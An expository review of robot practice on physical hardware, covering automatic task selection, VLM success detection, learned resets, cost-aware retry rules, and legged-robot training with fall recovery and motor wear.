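The robot in *Find Something You Can't Do* is a Franka arm at a table with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug tree (a stand with pegs for hanging mugs). Its eight tasks form four reversible pairs: putting a cube into the bowl and taking it out, stacking the cubes and unstacking them, opening the drawer and closing it, and hanging the mug and taking it off. The researchers, based mainly at TU Darmstadt, recorded 50 demonstrations of each task and used all 400 to adapt π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, to their table.

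Before each attempt, a vision-language model receives a picture of the table and identifies the state of the scene, such as whether the drawer is open. A fixed list of conditions determines which tasks are possible in that state. The program picks one, and the arm attempts it. The camera then takes a second picture from the same position, and the vision-language model compares the two pictures and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. This number is the reward for the attempt and also goes into the task's record. The next attempt starts from the scene as the last one left it.

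Tasks that have been going badly get more practice. Each task has the weight

w = max(ε, 1 − p)

where p is its success rate over the last 20 attempts and ε is a small positive number. Without ε, a task with 20 successes in a row would never come up again, and nobody would notice if the robot got worse at it. The chance of picking a task is its weight divided by the total weight of all feasible tasks. Before practice begins, test attempts by the adapted VLA fill the records.

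Suppose one cube sits on the other, the drawer is closed and the mug is on the table. The following example uses invented success counts to show how the program would choose.

| Feasible task | Successes in last 20 | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the top cube off | 18 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Open the drawer | 12 | 0.40 | 32% |
| Hang the mug | 5 | 0.75 | 60% |

If the program picks the mug and the arm hangs it, hanging the mug becomes impossible and taking it off becomes possible. If the arm has succeeded in 16 of its last 20 attempts at taking the mug off, the weight for that task is 0.2, and the three chances become 14% for the cube, 57% for the drawer and 29% for the mug. Hanging the mug is still the robot's weakest skill, but the robot can't practice it again until the mug is off the tree.

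Even without the weights, pairing the tasks gives the robot more practice at the one it does worse. If a robot hangs the mug in one of every four attempts and removes it in four of every five, it needs an average of 4 attempts to hang it and 1.25 to remove it, provided failed attempts leave the mug within reach. The robot then practises hanging about three times as often as removing. The weights probably matter most for dividing time between pairs, such as the mug tasks and the drawer tasks. The robot improved much more slowly when the researchers removed the weighting.

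### Correcting the VLA without changing it

Practice does not change the VLA itself. A small second network, called a residual policy, learns a correction to each of its commands:

a = clip(a_VLA + α · Δa)

Here a_VLA is the VLA's command, Δa is the correction, α limits its size, and "clip" keeps the result within the allowed range. The correction starts at zero, so the robot initially moves as the VLA directs. If the gripper keeps closing slightly to the left of the mug's handle, the residual policy can learn to shift it to the right. Because the correction is limited, it is much less useful for a movement that the VLA never comes close to making.

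A new correction may also make things worse, so a gate compares the two commands before the arm moves. The arm uses the corrected command only if

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_VLA) > δ

where Q is the average estimate of ten critics and δ is a fixed margin. With a margin of 0.05, for example, the arm would follow a corrected command worth 0.70 over a VLA command worth 0.62. If the corrected command were worth only 0.64, the arm would follow the VLA. The critics learn from both the demonstrations and the robot's own attempts. Without the gate, the robot again improved much less.

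Leave No Trace also used critics to block actions, but its critics estimated whether the robot could get back to the start, while FIND's estimate only whether the task will succeed. FIND's gate therefore does not directly protect against dropping a cube out of reach or striking the drawer, and it never checks whether the VLA's own command is dangerous.

### One manual reset every 15 attempts

The researchers ran the whole process five times. At each checkpoint, people scored 20 attempts at each task in each run. Average success rose from 55% to 71.9%. The final figure is based on 800 attempts, so luck in the test is unlikely to explain the gain.

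A robot that fails more than one attempt in four is still far from reliable. Dong and colleagues had no failures in their tests, but they trained on one task at a time with human help. FIND had to improve at eight tasks at once, with no human takeovers or scoring during practice.

In one six-hour run, the arm made 456 attempts, or one every 47 seconds. People had to restore the scene 30 times:

| Reason for the manual reset | Number |
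|---|---|
| An object fell into an awkward position | 21 |
| Objects were hard to separate | 7 |
| An object was out of the arm's reach | 2 |

Only the last two cases were clearly irreversible. The other 28 resembled Zhang and Weihs's near-irreversible states, from which a more skilful arm could have carried on. The researchers traced most of the trouble to positions that were rare in the training data, such as a mug lying at an unusual angle.

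Restoring the scene by hand after every attempt would have taken 456 resets, so FIND avoided about 93% of them. But it still needed 30, one every 12 minutes on average, and the longest stretch without help was 48 minutes, so somebody had to stay nearby for the whole six hours. The mock kitchen and the MEDAL++ arm each needed a reset only about once an hour, though the kitchen had no loose objects and MEDAL++ practised one pair of tasks at a time.

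Two recent surveys argue for counting this kind of help. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends that evaluations record human resets alongside learning results, and *Physical AI* (2026) says that any remaining resets and supervision should count as part of the work of collecting data. FIND's list of causes is a good start, but a full accounting would also include how many minutes each reset took.

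The experiments also did not compare FIND with a version that restored the scene after each attempt, whether by hand or with a learned policy. The researchers did test FIND without its weights and without its gate. The results therefore show that this kind of practice improves a VLA, but not that choosing a new task works better than resetting the old one.

### Can a vision-language model tell whether an attempt worked?

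FIND's rewards all come from a vision-language model. If the model scores a failed attempt as a success, the robot learns to repeat the failed movement. The task's recorded success rate also rises, so the program picks that task less often. The mistake need not affect which tasks the program treats as possible next, because the model checks the scene again before each attempt.

FIND tested five models on 100 pairs of before-and-after pictures that people had labelled, and the models scored between 95% and 100%. GPT-5.6 Terra, which FIND used, got all 100 right in an average of 2.6 seconds each, though with only 100 pairs its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. It also listed feasible tasks with 96% accuracy on 100 scenes.

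Success detectors do much worse across a wider range of robots and tasks. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 50%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 77%. It scored 84% and 79% on the two sets most like FIND's, where a model sees only the start and end of an attempt. The models tended to answer "success" when the pictures were unclear. In one case, an apple fell before it reached a bowl, but a model described it as clearly visible inside.

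Navasardyan and colleagues did not test GPT-5.6 Terra, and newer models may do better. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored attempts by one type of low-cost arm with 93.3% balanced accuracy, using four images per attempt. Chen's own detector, trained on about 52,600 recorded attempts, reached 95.2% on that arm but only 78.2% on robots and laboratories that were new to it. People also find some attempts hard to score. When one person labelled 200 clips from public robot datasets, 65 were too ambiguous to call a success or a failure.

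FIND's much higher scores are probably due largely to its tasks. A picture usually shows whether a cube is in a bowl or a mug is on a mug tree. In FailBench, models did well when success depended on which object had moved, but no model exceeded 60% on assembly tasks that depended on close contact between parts. A plug a millimetre short of its socket looks almost the same as one that is fully in. For that task, a program that checks whether the lamp has lit is a more reliable source of reward, and in ENPIRE coding agents write such checks themselves.

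Asking the question differently can help. *RADAR* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes false successes in an earlier system to its reliance on a single question, and splits the judgement into three stages. The best model on FailBench gained about two percentage points when a first step cropped the picture to the relevant part, which is small compared with the difference between easy and hard tasks.

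### Does a robot that can reset a scene already know the task?

*Find Something You Can't Do* justifies its approach with an argument against learned resets. It says that a robot able to restore any scene might already have much of the skill it is supposed to learn, and that restoring displaced objects can be harder than the original task.

Good evidence supports this for loose objects. Wu and colleagues, for example, tried and failed to train a reset for pick-and-place. FIND's results also support it, since the adapted VLA could attempt all eight tasks but often could not recover a mug or cube that had landed badly.

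To practise one task repeatedly, a robot only needs to get from where its attempts usually end to somewhere it can start again, which is often easier than the task itself. It doesn't need to be able to restore any scene. Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse to Advance*, tested this on four physical tasks, including putting a disk on a rod. They trained a policy to undo each task from 50 demonstrations, and used the same recordings, played backwards, to give the policy for the task itself its initial training. On average, the undo policies restored the scene in 84.4% of cycles. The task policies succeeded on 40% of attempts in the first round of practice and 70% in the fourth.

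An operator restored the scene whenever the undo policy failed, about once every six cycles. Each cycle has one attempt in each direction, so this is one manual reset every 13 attempts, close to FIND's one in 15. The robots and tasks were different, so the comparison doesn't show which method needs less help, but it gives no reason to abandon learned resets.

In *RoboClaw*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found an even larger difference between doing a task and undoing it. Their first policy for inserting a lipstick into a narrow slot succeeded on 2 of 50 attempts, while the policy for undoing this succeeded on 43 of 50. Across four tasks, the undo policies succeeded 36 to 43 times out of 50, compared with 2 to 23 for the first forward policies. However, Li and colleagues deliberately made the undo tasks simpler, and Qiao and colleagues chose tasks that are easier in reverse, so neither result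 applies to every task. Even in FIND's demonstrations, taking the mug off the tree took nearly twice as many steps as hanging it.

The argument is therefore convincing for arbitrary scenes, but it is a weak reason to avoid learned resets altogether. FIND itself relies on them, because half of its tasks undo the other half. It needed 50 demonstrations in each direction, as did MEDAL++, which had an explicit policy for undoing each task. The main difference is that FIND can do other tasks before undoing a task. With the mug on the tree, the arm can open the drawer or stack the cubes before taking the mug off.

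Other systems also relax what counts as a reset. The check in *Recova* (2026) accepts any arrangement equivalent to the original, so objects need not return to their exact positions. In RADAR, the vision-language model plans each task together with the steps to undo it, in reverse order. If the robot fails to undo a task, the program keeps the recording of the successful attempt and plans a new task from the scene as it stands. This combines a reset policy with FIND's approach.

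### Where the scheme stops working

FIND relies on tasks that leave the scene ready for another useful task. The researchers acknowledge that it may not extend to tasks that don't.

The library is fixed, and people write the conditions that determine when each task is possible. This keeps the vision-language model from inventing instructions the VLA cannot follow. It also means practice stops if the table reaches a state the library does not cover. For example, a mug lying on its side under the drawer handle may need to be stood up first, but "stand the mug up" is not one of the eight tasks.

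The VLA also has to succeed some of the time before practice begins. The weighting rule makes this requirement stricter, because a task that always fails has the maximum weight of 1. Alongside two feasible tasks that each succeed 80% of the time, it would take up about 71% of attempts. Until the first success, those attempts would earn no reward, and the arm might drop something each time.

RoboClaw shows one way to extend such a library. Early in training, a person often had to restore the scene when a failed grasp knocked over a bottle. Li and colleagues gradually added policies for recovering from common failures, which the robot could then use without help. FIND's list of 30 manual resets would be a good source of the first recovery tasks, since 21 of them began with an object that had landed the wrong way.

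## A home-built arm that records the cost of every attempt

FIND picks its next task from recent success rates, so an attempt that takes 48 seconds counts the same as one that takes 18. In *Practice Is Not Free*, published in November 2026, Vedant Telrandhe and Sushil Sharma argue that a robot should also consider the cost of each attempt. They built a cheap arm, recorded the cost of everything it did, and tested a common rule for when a robot should stop and call a person.

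### The arm and its two tasks

The arm is an SO-101, an open-source design with 3D-printed parts and six small motors. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) puts the parts at about $120 to $150, compared with roughly $4,900 for one arm of ALOHA, an older low-cost research design. Telrandhe and Sharma printed and assembled their own arm, added two webcams and recorded demonstrations with a games controller.

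One policy moves a cube from a taped square on the table to a tray, and another brings it back, so each task resets the other. Both are action-chunking transformers (ACT), small networks that plan a series of movements at once. Cadene, Alibert and colleagues (2026) report in *LeRobot* that ACT can learn a task from as few as 50 demonstrations but needs retraining when conditions change. Here the policy that places the cube was trained on 43 demonstrations and the one that retrieves it on 76. The researchers kept both policies fixed during the attempts, so the experiment measures the resources used by attempts but not how much a robot could learn from them.

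The arm needed some changes before it could run unattended. The place policy worked when tested alone but failed all five times in the loop, because each attempt started wherever the last one had ended, whereas every demonstration had started from the same pose. Returning the arm to that pose between attempts, which takes about five seconds, fixed this. The success detector also counted a cube held above the tray as inside it, so the program now waits until the cube has stayed still for 15 frames.

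Even then, the place policy succeeded in only 28 of 47 attempts in the loop, where the arm had to continue from wherever its own earlier actions had left the cube. In a normal test, where a person positioned the cube, it succeeded in all ten trials.

### Putting a price on an attempt

After each attempt, the program records whether it succeeded, how many seconds it took, how far the joints travelled and how often a person had stepped in. Joint travel is

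d = Σ_τ Σ_j |q_{τ,j} − q_{τ−1,j}|

where q_{τ,j} is the angle of joint j at step τ. If one joint turns 30 degrees and back while another turns 10, the total is 70 degrees.

Joint travel is meant to approximate wear but misses some of it. An arm pressing down on the table hardly moves, yet its motors strain and heat up. Li, whose company sells a robot with motors from the same maker, attributes failures in those motors to overheating when a joint is stuck, but publishes no measurements (*Nori A3*, 2026). Gears can wear out too. *Physical Atari* (2026) reports that some servos' internal gears failed after extended use, while metal gears showed no wear after several weeks of continuous running.

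Heat also affects performance before anything breaks. In *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, Sagar and Senanayake (2026) adjusted a policy's commands to the state of the motors and raised success on a heated physical arm by 10% to 15%. They note that most servos of this kind already report temperature and current, so a record of each attempt could include both. Telrandhe and Sharma acknowledge that they have not compared joint travel with either.

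To choose between attempts, the program needs a common scale. The proposed objective is

J = E[ Σ_n (G_n − λ_t·t_n − λ_d·d_n − λ_h·h_n) ]

where G_n is the improvement in the robot's skill from attempt n, t_n is its duration, d_n its joint travel and h_n the number of times a person had to step in. The weight λ_t is the price of a second of robot time, λ_d the price of a degree of joint travel, and λ_h the price of one interruption. An operator with other work to do would set λ_h high, and a laboratory with an arm that is expensive to repair would raise λ_d. There is no term for the risk to the person who reaches in.

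With fixed policies there is no improvement to measure, so G_n becomes 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose each second of robot time lowers the score by 0.01, each interruption lowers it by 0.2, and joint travel doesn't affect it. An 18-second success then scores 0.82. A 48-second failure scores −0.48, or −0.68 if it also causes an interruption by knocking the cube out of reach.

The objective in *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) accounts for part of this by subtracting a penalty for each step in which a person intervenes, but it does not penalize robot time or wear. The system corrects unproductive attempts by itself, and it reduced the share of steps with human intervention from 34.3% to 14.6% across five tasks.

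### Keep trying, or ask for help after two failures?

In a ten-minute pilot session, failed attempts took up 56% of the time the policies were in control. In the last two attempts, the arm hovered a centimetre or two above the cube and didn't reach down far enough to grasp it. The program would have kept choosing the same task indefinitely, at 48 seconds per attempt.

A retry limit is the obvious remedy, and Leave No Trace has a similar rule for repeated failed resets. So Telrandhe and Sharma compared two rules. Under "keep trying", the program attempts whichever task the cube's position allows and calls a person only when the cube is outside both areas. Under the other rule, it also calls a person after two failures in a row. The arm ran for 51 minutes in total, not counting the time when someone was helping.

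| | Keep trying | Ask after two failures |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 3 | 2 |
| Attempts | 47 | 32 |
| Success rate | 79% | 66% |
| Execution time lost to failures | 27% | 36% |
| Robot time per success | 50 s | 57 s |
| Joint travel per success | 7,690° | 8,326° |
| Times a person stepped in | 5 | 6 |
| Human time per success | 2.3 s | 10.4 s |

Execution time includes only the periods when a policy is moving the arm. Returning to the starting pose and waiting for the success detector took another 26% of all robot time under "keep trying" and 27% under the retry limit. Under "keep trying", this was more than the 20% lost to failures, so a faster return to the starting pose might save as much time as a better policy.

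The retry limit did worse on every measure of cost, but this is weak evidence that it is a worse rule. If both rules had the same true success rate, chance would produce a gap this large about 21% of the time. Every "keep trying" session had a higher success rate than every session with the limit, but there are only ten ways to divide five sessions into groups of three and two, so chance alone would produce this separation one time in ten. The researchers also had to refit the wrist partway through.

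The limit is unlikely to have lowered the success rate by 13 percentage points, because both rules used the same fixed policies and the limit stopped practice only three times.

### Why the retry limit saved no time

A retry limit saves time only if one failure makes another more likely, which apparently wasn't the case on this arm. Place attempts straight after a failed one succeeded 8 times out of 13 (62%), compared with 60% for all place attempts. Excluding cases where a person had reset the scene in between, 6 out of 10 succeeded. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect, but it gives no reason to interrupt the robot.

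Most failures also took little time. Typically, the gripper opened over the tray but the cube landed beside it, which ended the attempt early. Of the 19 failed place attempts, 11 were shorter than the median successful one, and only 7 ran close to the 48-second limit.

The hovering problem from the pilot, which the retry limit was supposed to contain, had largely gone by then, probably because the researchers had retrained the retrieve policy with 25 extra demonstrations that began from failure states. The retrained policy succeeded 30 times out of 32.

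The retry limit also explains little of the difference in human time. Of the 10.4 seconds per success under the limit, 2.5 went on setting up sessions, 7.1 on cubes knocked out of reach, and only 0.8 on stops that needed a person only because of the limit. One 130-second repair, spread over 21 successes, accounts for about 6 of the 10.4 seconds.

### When is it worth calling a person?

The records allow a direct calculation. A requested reset took 8.8 seconds of a person's time, and a success took 50 seconds of robot time under "keep trying". Calling for help is worthwhile if

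(p_fresh − p_now) × 50 > λ_h × 8.8

where p_now is the chance that the next attempt succeeds from the current scene, p_fresh is the chance after a reset, and λ_h is now the value of a second of human time relative to a second of robot time. If the two are equally valuable, the reset must raise the chance of success by at least 8.8/50, or about 18 percentage points. If human time is worth four times as much, it must raise it by 70 points.

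An arm stuck above a cube could easily meet this test. If its chance of success had fallen to 20% and a reset would restore it to 90%, calling a person would save 35 seconds of robot time and take 8.8 seconds of the person's work.

Telrandhe and Sharma applied the rule to their logs, estimating both chances at each decision from earlier attempts only. The estimated benefit of a reset was negative at all ten decisions, so the rule never called for help, whatever penalty they set for doing so, from 0.05 to 4. It would have skipped both of the retry limit's avoidable stops. However, they tested the rule only by replaying logs, and it has not yet controlled the arm. They plan to run 20 sessions with each of four rules, including versions that can move the cube to a new starting position instead of simply trying again.

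*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) tests a learned rule of this general kind on robots exploring tunnel-like spaces. The program learned from past missions how much progress the robot made alone and how much it made after human help. It achieved more progress per call for help than fixed thresholds did, and it reduced the operator's workload. The value of help probably varies more in that setting, because a navigating robot can stay stuck behind an obstacle.

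The answer also depends on the penalty someone chooses for each action. In *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*, Vats, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had an arm and a person sort objects from a conveyor. The penalty was 50 points when the person handled an object, 100 when they taught the robot a skill, and less for questions and robot work. In runs where teaching worked, their planner, COIL, averaged 870 points, compared with 1,075 for an earlier method. It asked fewer questions, which explains part of the difference, but it left the person about 12 of the 20 objects to sort, rather than 10, so its advantage would shrink if human sorting carried a higher penalty.

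### Deliberate Practice: planning for a fixed number of attempts

Choosing what to practice is harder when a robot has several skills to learn and limited time. In *Practice Makes Perfect* (Kumar, Silver and colleagues, 2024), a robot estimates how reliable each skill is, predicts how much one more round of practice would improve it, and practices the skill that would most increase success on its actual tasks. A four-legged Spot robot with an arm used this method to learn two household-style jobs. After 240 skill executions, which took one to three hours, average success rose from 0% to 80% on one job and from 53% to 93% on the other, though each of the five runs had only three test tasks.

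The weakness of this approach is that it looks only one step ahead. Vats, Harithas and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberate Practice*, give an example with a budget of 20 attempts. Skill A alone earns a reward of 1, while skill B followed by skill C earns 4. Each skill starts with a 10% success rate and gains 10 points per practice attempt. After one attempt, the expected reward is

- practising A: 0.2 × 1 = 0.20
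- practising B or C: 0.2 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.08

A robot that looks one step ahead therefore keeps practising A and ends with a reward of 1. Nine attempts each on B and C would have given a reward of 4. The better choice depends on the number of attempts available. With six attempts, A is better, at 0.70 compared with 0.64 for an even split between B and C. With eight, B and C are better, at 1.00 compared with 0.90.

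Deliberate Practice makes this choice in three steps. It first predicts each skill's success rate after b practice attempts, usually as

min(1, p + Δ·b)

where p is the current rate and Δ is the gain per attempt, updated from the robot's actual progress. An optimisation program then searches for the combination of task plan and practice schedule with the highest expected reward, subject to the total number of attempts. Finally, the robot practises the chosen skills in order, using each one it masters to reach the starting point of the next. The schedule is provably optimal, but only if the predictions are right. If they are too optimistic, the robot may spend its whole budget on a plan it cannot learn in time.

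In a simulated tidying task, lower drawers gave a higher reward but required the robot to close the ones above. Deliberate Practice chose the top drawer with 100 attempts, the middle one with 150 and the bottom one with 250, while the comparison methods kept to the easiest plan. In a larger version with four objects, practising at random beat the one-step method, which found no single skill whose improvement would raise the reward.

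A physical robot could either toast bread for a reward of 1 or heat oatmeal in a microwave for a reward of 2. Toasting required one new skill, pressing the lever, while heating the oatmeal required opening and closing the microwave door. The robot tried six settings of a movement at a time and used the best three to choose the next six, within fixed limits on its stiffness and force settings. It learned to make toast in 30 attempts and to heat the oatmeal in 60.

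Both methods still assume that every practice attempt takes the same effort. In the Spot experiments, the robot sometimes had to carry out up to 19 skills in a row before it could practise sweeping toys into a bin once, but the rule for choosing a skill did not account for the length of this preparation.

This can change which choice is best. Suppose in the example above, each attempt at A takes 18 seconds, each attempt at B or C takes 48, and the robot has six minutes. It can either master A and earn a reward of 1, or make seven attempts at B and C combined, for an expected reward of 0.4 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.8. Deliberate Practice could handle this by limiting total seconds instead of total attempts, since the constraint would still be a sum. Human time is harder to include, because nobody knows in advance which attempt will knock the cube out of reach.

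The scheduler proposed in *Practice Is Not Free* would measure the cost of each attempt, but it would choose attempts one at a time based on recent results, so it could still neglect a skill that becomes useful only after long practice.

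## Robots that learn to walk: falls, wear and getting up again

A legged robot that fails usually falls, which may break something and stops practice until the robot is upright again. The home-built arm, by contrast, can try again within seconds of dropping its cube beside the tray. Walking well also creates work, because the robot soon reaches the edge of the training area and someone has to carry it back.

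Falls are most frequent at the start of training, when the commands are close to random. Two-legged robots are especially likely to fall because they must balance constantly. *ToddlerBot* (2025) describes an open-source humanoid, 56 cm tall and weighing about 3.5 kg, that survived up to seven falls before something broke. The repair took 21 minutes of 3D printing and 14 minutes of assembly. Falls are much harder on larger robots. A humanoid twice as tall with the same proportions weighs about eight times as much and falls twice as far, so it hits the floor with about 16 times the energy.

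Getting the robot back into position also takes time. In *Towards General and Autonomous Learning of Core Skills* (2020), a four-legged robot learned to walk forward in about 130 attempts, which added up to 40 minutes of practice. With resets, the experiment took about two hours.

### What random exploration does to motors

Many algorithms explore by adding a random number to each command:

a = μ(s) + ε

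where μ(s) is the policy's choice in situation s and ε is a fresh random draw at every step. Suppose the policy wants a leg to stay still. Of any three successive draws, the middle one is the highest or the lowest two times out of three, so the command changes direction on about two-thirds of all steps. At 50 commands a second, that is about 33 reversals a second. Each reversal that reaches the gears closes the small gap between their teeth from the other side, with a knock.

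The noise is also a poor way to explore. A leg is too heavy to follow such fast changes, so successive pushes partly cancel out and the robot mostly shakes in place.

Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, tried ordinary noise on a robot neck that moves by pulling on four tendons. They had to stop early, because the tendons were rubbing on their bearings and would have snapped. As a stand-in for wear, they used a "continuity cost":

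C = 100 × average of ((a_next − a) / a_range)²

A constant command has a continuity cost of 0, and one that jumps between its limits at every step has a continuity cost of 100. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 15% of the range scores 100 × 2 × 0.15² = 4.5. Continuity cost differs from joint travel, the measure in *Practice Is Not Free*, because a long slow sweep adds a lot of travel but almost no continuity cost.

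Their remedy makes the noise a function of the robot's state. The program draws the function's parameters at random and keeps them for n steps, so the noise changes smoothly as the robot moves. Setting n = 1 gives ordinary noise, while a very large n leaves too little variety within a long attempt. On a simulated hopping robot, n = 8 cut the continuity cost from 3.6 to 2.4 without lowering the score. After two hours of training on the physical neck without a filter, the learned controller was as precise as one that engineers had built from a model of the neck.

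A simpler remedy is a low-pass filter, which removes fast changes from the commands before they reach the motors. But the filter can make learning harder, because the effect of each command then depends on earlier ones. When Smith and colleagues tested such a filter on a simulated walking robot, it slowed learning.

There is still little direct evidence of how much wear smoother exploration prevents. *Fade to... Red?* (2026) compares 50 ways of changing the smoothness of the noise during training, but only on simulated arms, and it calculates jerk from the commands rather than from measured motion.

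Experimenters also limit the forces. Raffin and colleagues, for example, kept the tension in each tendon between 10 and 40 newtons. For legged robots, experimenters usually add padding and a prepared way of standing up.

### Ha and colleagues: choosing which way to walk

Minitaur is a 7 kg four-legged robot about 60 cm long. Haarnoja and colleagues had trained one to walk in about two hours, but people had to intervene hundreds of times in a single run. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) set out to remove the two main reasons for these interventions, which were the robot leaving the training area and falling over.

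To keep the robot inside an area of 5 by 2 metres, they trained one policy to walk forward and another to walk backward. Before each attempt, the program located the centre of the area and chose the policy that would take the robot towards it. Alternating between the policies would not have worked, because one gait may improve faster than the other and carry the robot out. The method worked even with barely trained policies, since after 10 to 20 attempts the robot usually moved at least a centimetre in the right direction. Gupta and colleagues' robot hand and FIND later used the same principle with objects.

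If the robot came close to the boundary during an attempt, the program stopped it. The critic still counted the reward the robot could have earned by walking on. Otherwise, the critic would have learned that walking well cuts off all further reward.

Falls needed a different solution. Each one cost more than 12 seconds of standing up, which was longer than a whole attempt. Ha and colleagues set a limit of 15 degrees on how far the body could tip forward or back (pitch) and 30 degrees on how far it could tip sideways (roll). The safety margin at any moment is

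f = min(15° − |pitch|, 30° − |roll|)

and training maximises the total of r + λ·f, where r is the walking reward. With a pitch of 20 degrees, the margin is −5. The weight λ rises when the margin tends to be negative and falls when there is room to spare, so nobody has to find the right value by hand.

In simulation, the robot fell about 40 times while learning this way, compared with more than 100 times without the limit. The best fixed weight led to even fewer falls, but finding it takes many training runs, and on hardware the robot would fall during those too. The limit only discourages leaning, so it cannot guarantee that the robot stays upright.

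When the physical robot fell, a hand-written routine stood it up. Ha and colleagues also filtered the commands to reduce motor wear and hung the cables from a swivelling rod overhead to keep the robot from getting tangled. On a flat floor, it learned to walk in both directions in an hour and a half. Two of the three runs needed no manual resets, and the third needed two, when the robot got stuck in a corner.

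Training took longer on more difficult surfaces: 5.5 hours on a foam mattress and 4.5 hours on rubber doormats, whose crevices caught the robot's feet. People had to help 20 to 30 times, which Ha and colleagues attribute mainly to the smaller training areas. A robot can also fall without needing a manual reset, and Ha and colleagues report fall counts only from simulation. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can complete training without being picked up, but not how many impacts it took.

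### Walking in 20 minutes

A robot that needs fewer attempts falls less often. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained an A1, a commercial four-legged robot with 12 motors, to walk from scratch in about 20 minutes. They used no simulated practice for the walking policy and no new algorithm. The gain came mainly from learning more from each step. The program updated the critic 20 times after every command, with standard techniques to keep it from overfitting. The robot received 20 commands a second, and the code was fast enough to finish these updates between commands on a laptop.

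They also narrowed what the robot could try by letting each joint move only about 11 or 23 degrees to either side of its normal position, depending on the joint. Without this limit, a simulated robot made no progress. The real robot failed less often when its normal position was a lower crouch.

In four runs on foam tiles, the robot first shuffled backward, then inched forward after 5 minutes. By 10 minutes it was taking large steps but losing its balance, and after 15 it had settled on a more cautious gait. It learned in about the same time on a mattress, deep bark mulch, a lawn and a sloping trail. On the mulch, it had to learn to kick its front legs free.

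In one early failure, the A1 learned to dive forward onto its head. The reward measured speed in the direction the robot's body was pointing, and a robot tipping onto its head briefly moves fast in that direction. Smith and colleagues fixed this by measuring speed along the ground instead. In a simulator, a mistake like this wastes computing time, but here the physical robot fell on its head each time.

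The robot wore a protective shell. After a fall, a separate policy from an earlier project got it back on its feet. People still lifted the robot to turn it round when it was about to leave the training area. The program detected this because no foot was touching the ground, gave a reward of 0 and continued training. Smith and colleagues' result is strong evidence that walking can be learned quickly on hardware. They do not report how often the robot fell or how often anyone lifted it, so their result gives less information than Ha and colleagues' about how much help the robot needs.

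### Robot-Trains-Robot: an arm that holds up a humanoid

Humanoids usually train in simulation, and when they practise on hardware they often hang from a fixed frame. The frame prevents falls, but it limits where the robot can go and drags on it as it moves. *Robot Trains Robot* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the frame with a robot arm. Four elastic ropes connect the arm to the shoulders of a ToddlerBot, which walks on a treadmill. A sensor at the end of the arm measures the pull on the ropes.

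The arm yields when the humanoid moves forward, backward or sideways, so it holds the humanoid up without steering it. If the humanoid leans too far or pulls hard on the ropes, the program registers a failure and the arm lifts the humanoid back into position. The arm replaces the person who would otherwise catch the humanoid and set it back on its feet.

The arm also makes the task harder as training proceeds. It starts high enough to carry part of the robot's weight, then is lowered by 2 cm over 50,000 steps until it gives almost no support. Hu and colleagues compared this with two fixed heights. When the arm stayed high, the reward rose quickly in training but dropped sharply when they lowered the arm for the test, because the robot had learned to rely on the ropes. When the arm stayed low, the robot fell often at the start, and those attempts gave poor data.

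A robot on a treadmill stays in one place, so its speed is hard to measure directly. The program instead speeds the treadmill up or slows it down according to the pull on the ropes and the lean of the body, and takes the belt's speed v as the robot's speed. The reward is

r = exp(−100 · (v − v_target)²)

With a target of 0.15 metres per second, a robot walking at 0.10 earns 0.78 and one walking at 0.05 earns 0.37.

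Hu and colleagues first trained a policy in 1,000 simulated versions of a robot that differed in friction, weight and other properties. The policy takes as input a list of numbers that identifies the version it is controlling. On the physical robot, they kept the policy fixed and adjusted only this list, together with a new critic. Adjusting the whole policy worked at first, but performance soon collapsed.

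After 20 minutes of practice, the humanoid walked about twice as fast as it had with only its simulator training. In a test at 0.15 metres per second, with three runs per setting, the average vertical force on the arm was 0.95 newtons, compared with 3.65 newtons for the same policy without practice. These forces are roughly 3% and 11% of the robot's weight of about 33 newtons. The ropes stayed attached during the test, so it does not show that the robot could walk as well without them.

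A second task involved no simulation. The humanoid hung from the arm by ropes, which are hard to simulate, and learned to swing by moving its legs. The reward was based on the size of the rhythmic pull on the sensor, and the robot learned to swing steadily within 15 minutes. It learned best when the arm helped it swing during part of the training. Hu and colleagues think this help gave the critic examples of good swinging, so the policy could learn to swing well on its own sooner.

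People still had to design the schedule for each task. The humanoid is also light enough for an arm that can carry 5 kg. Hu and colleagues suggest an industrial arm or an overhead crane for larger robots, but did not test either. The suggestion is plausible, since some industrial arms can lift 600 kg, but an arm that strong would be far more dangerous to anyone who stepped in to help. The published measurements cover speed, posture and rope forces, but not the number of falls or manual resets.

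Nothing holds up a humanoid outside the laboratory, so some researchers train robots to fall with less damage. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a test on a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid. A researcher pushed the robot over as it walked in place, and it braced itself with its limbs in a triangle that protected its most delicate parts. In *Robot Crash Course* (2025), a physical robot learned to fall softly and finish in a pose chosen by an artist. A policy of this kind could reduce the damage from falls while a robot learns to walk, although neither experiment tested this.

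### The Open Ant: a robot built to survive exploration

Most of these remedies make practice gentler, but Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, designed a robot that can withstand rough treatment and is quick to repair. It is a physical version of the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that many researchers use to test algorithms. The robot weighs 1.2 kg and has eight motors, a 3D-printed body and legs that cannot hit one another. It runs on mains power and can still walk after rolling onto its back, provided its knees can move through their full range. The parts cost about $2,200.

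The motors are larger than a robot of this size would normally have. When two legs carry the weight at an angle of 45 degrees, each knee must supply

(1.2 × 9.8 / 2) × 0.16 × sin 45° ≈ 0.66 newton-metres

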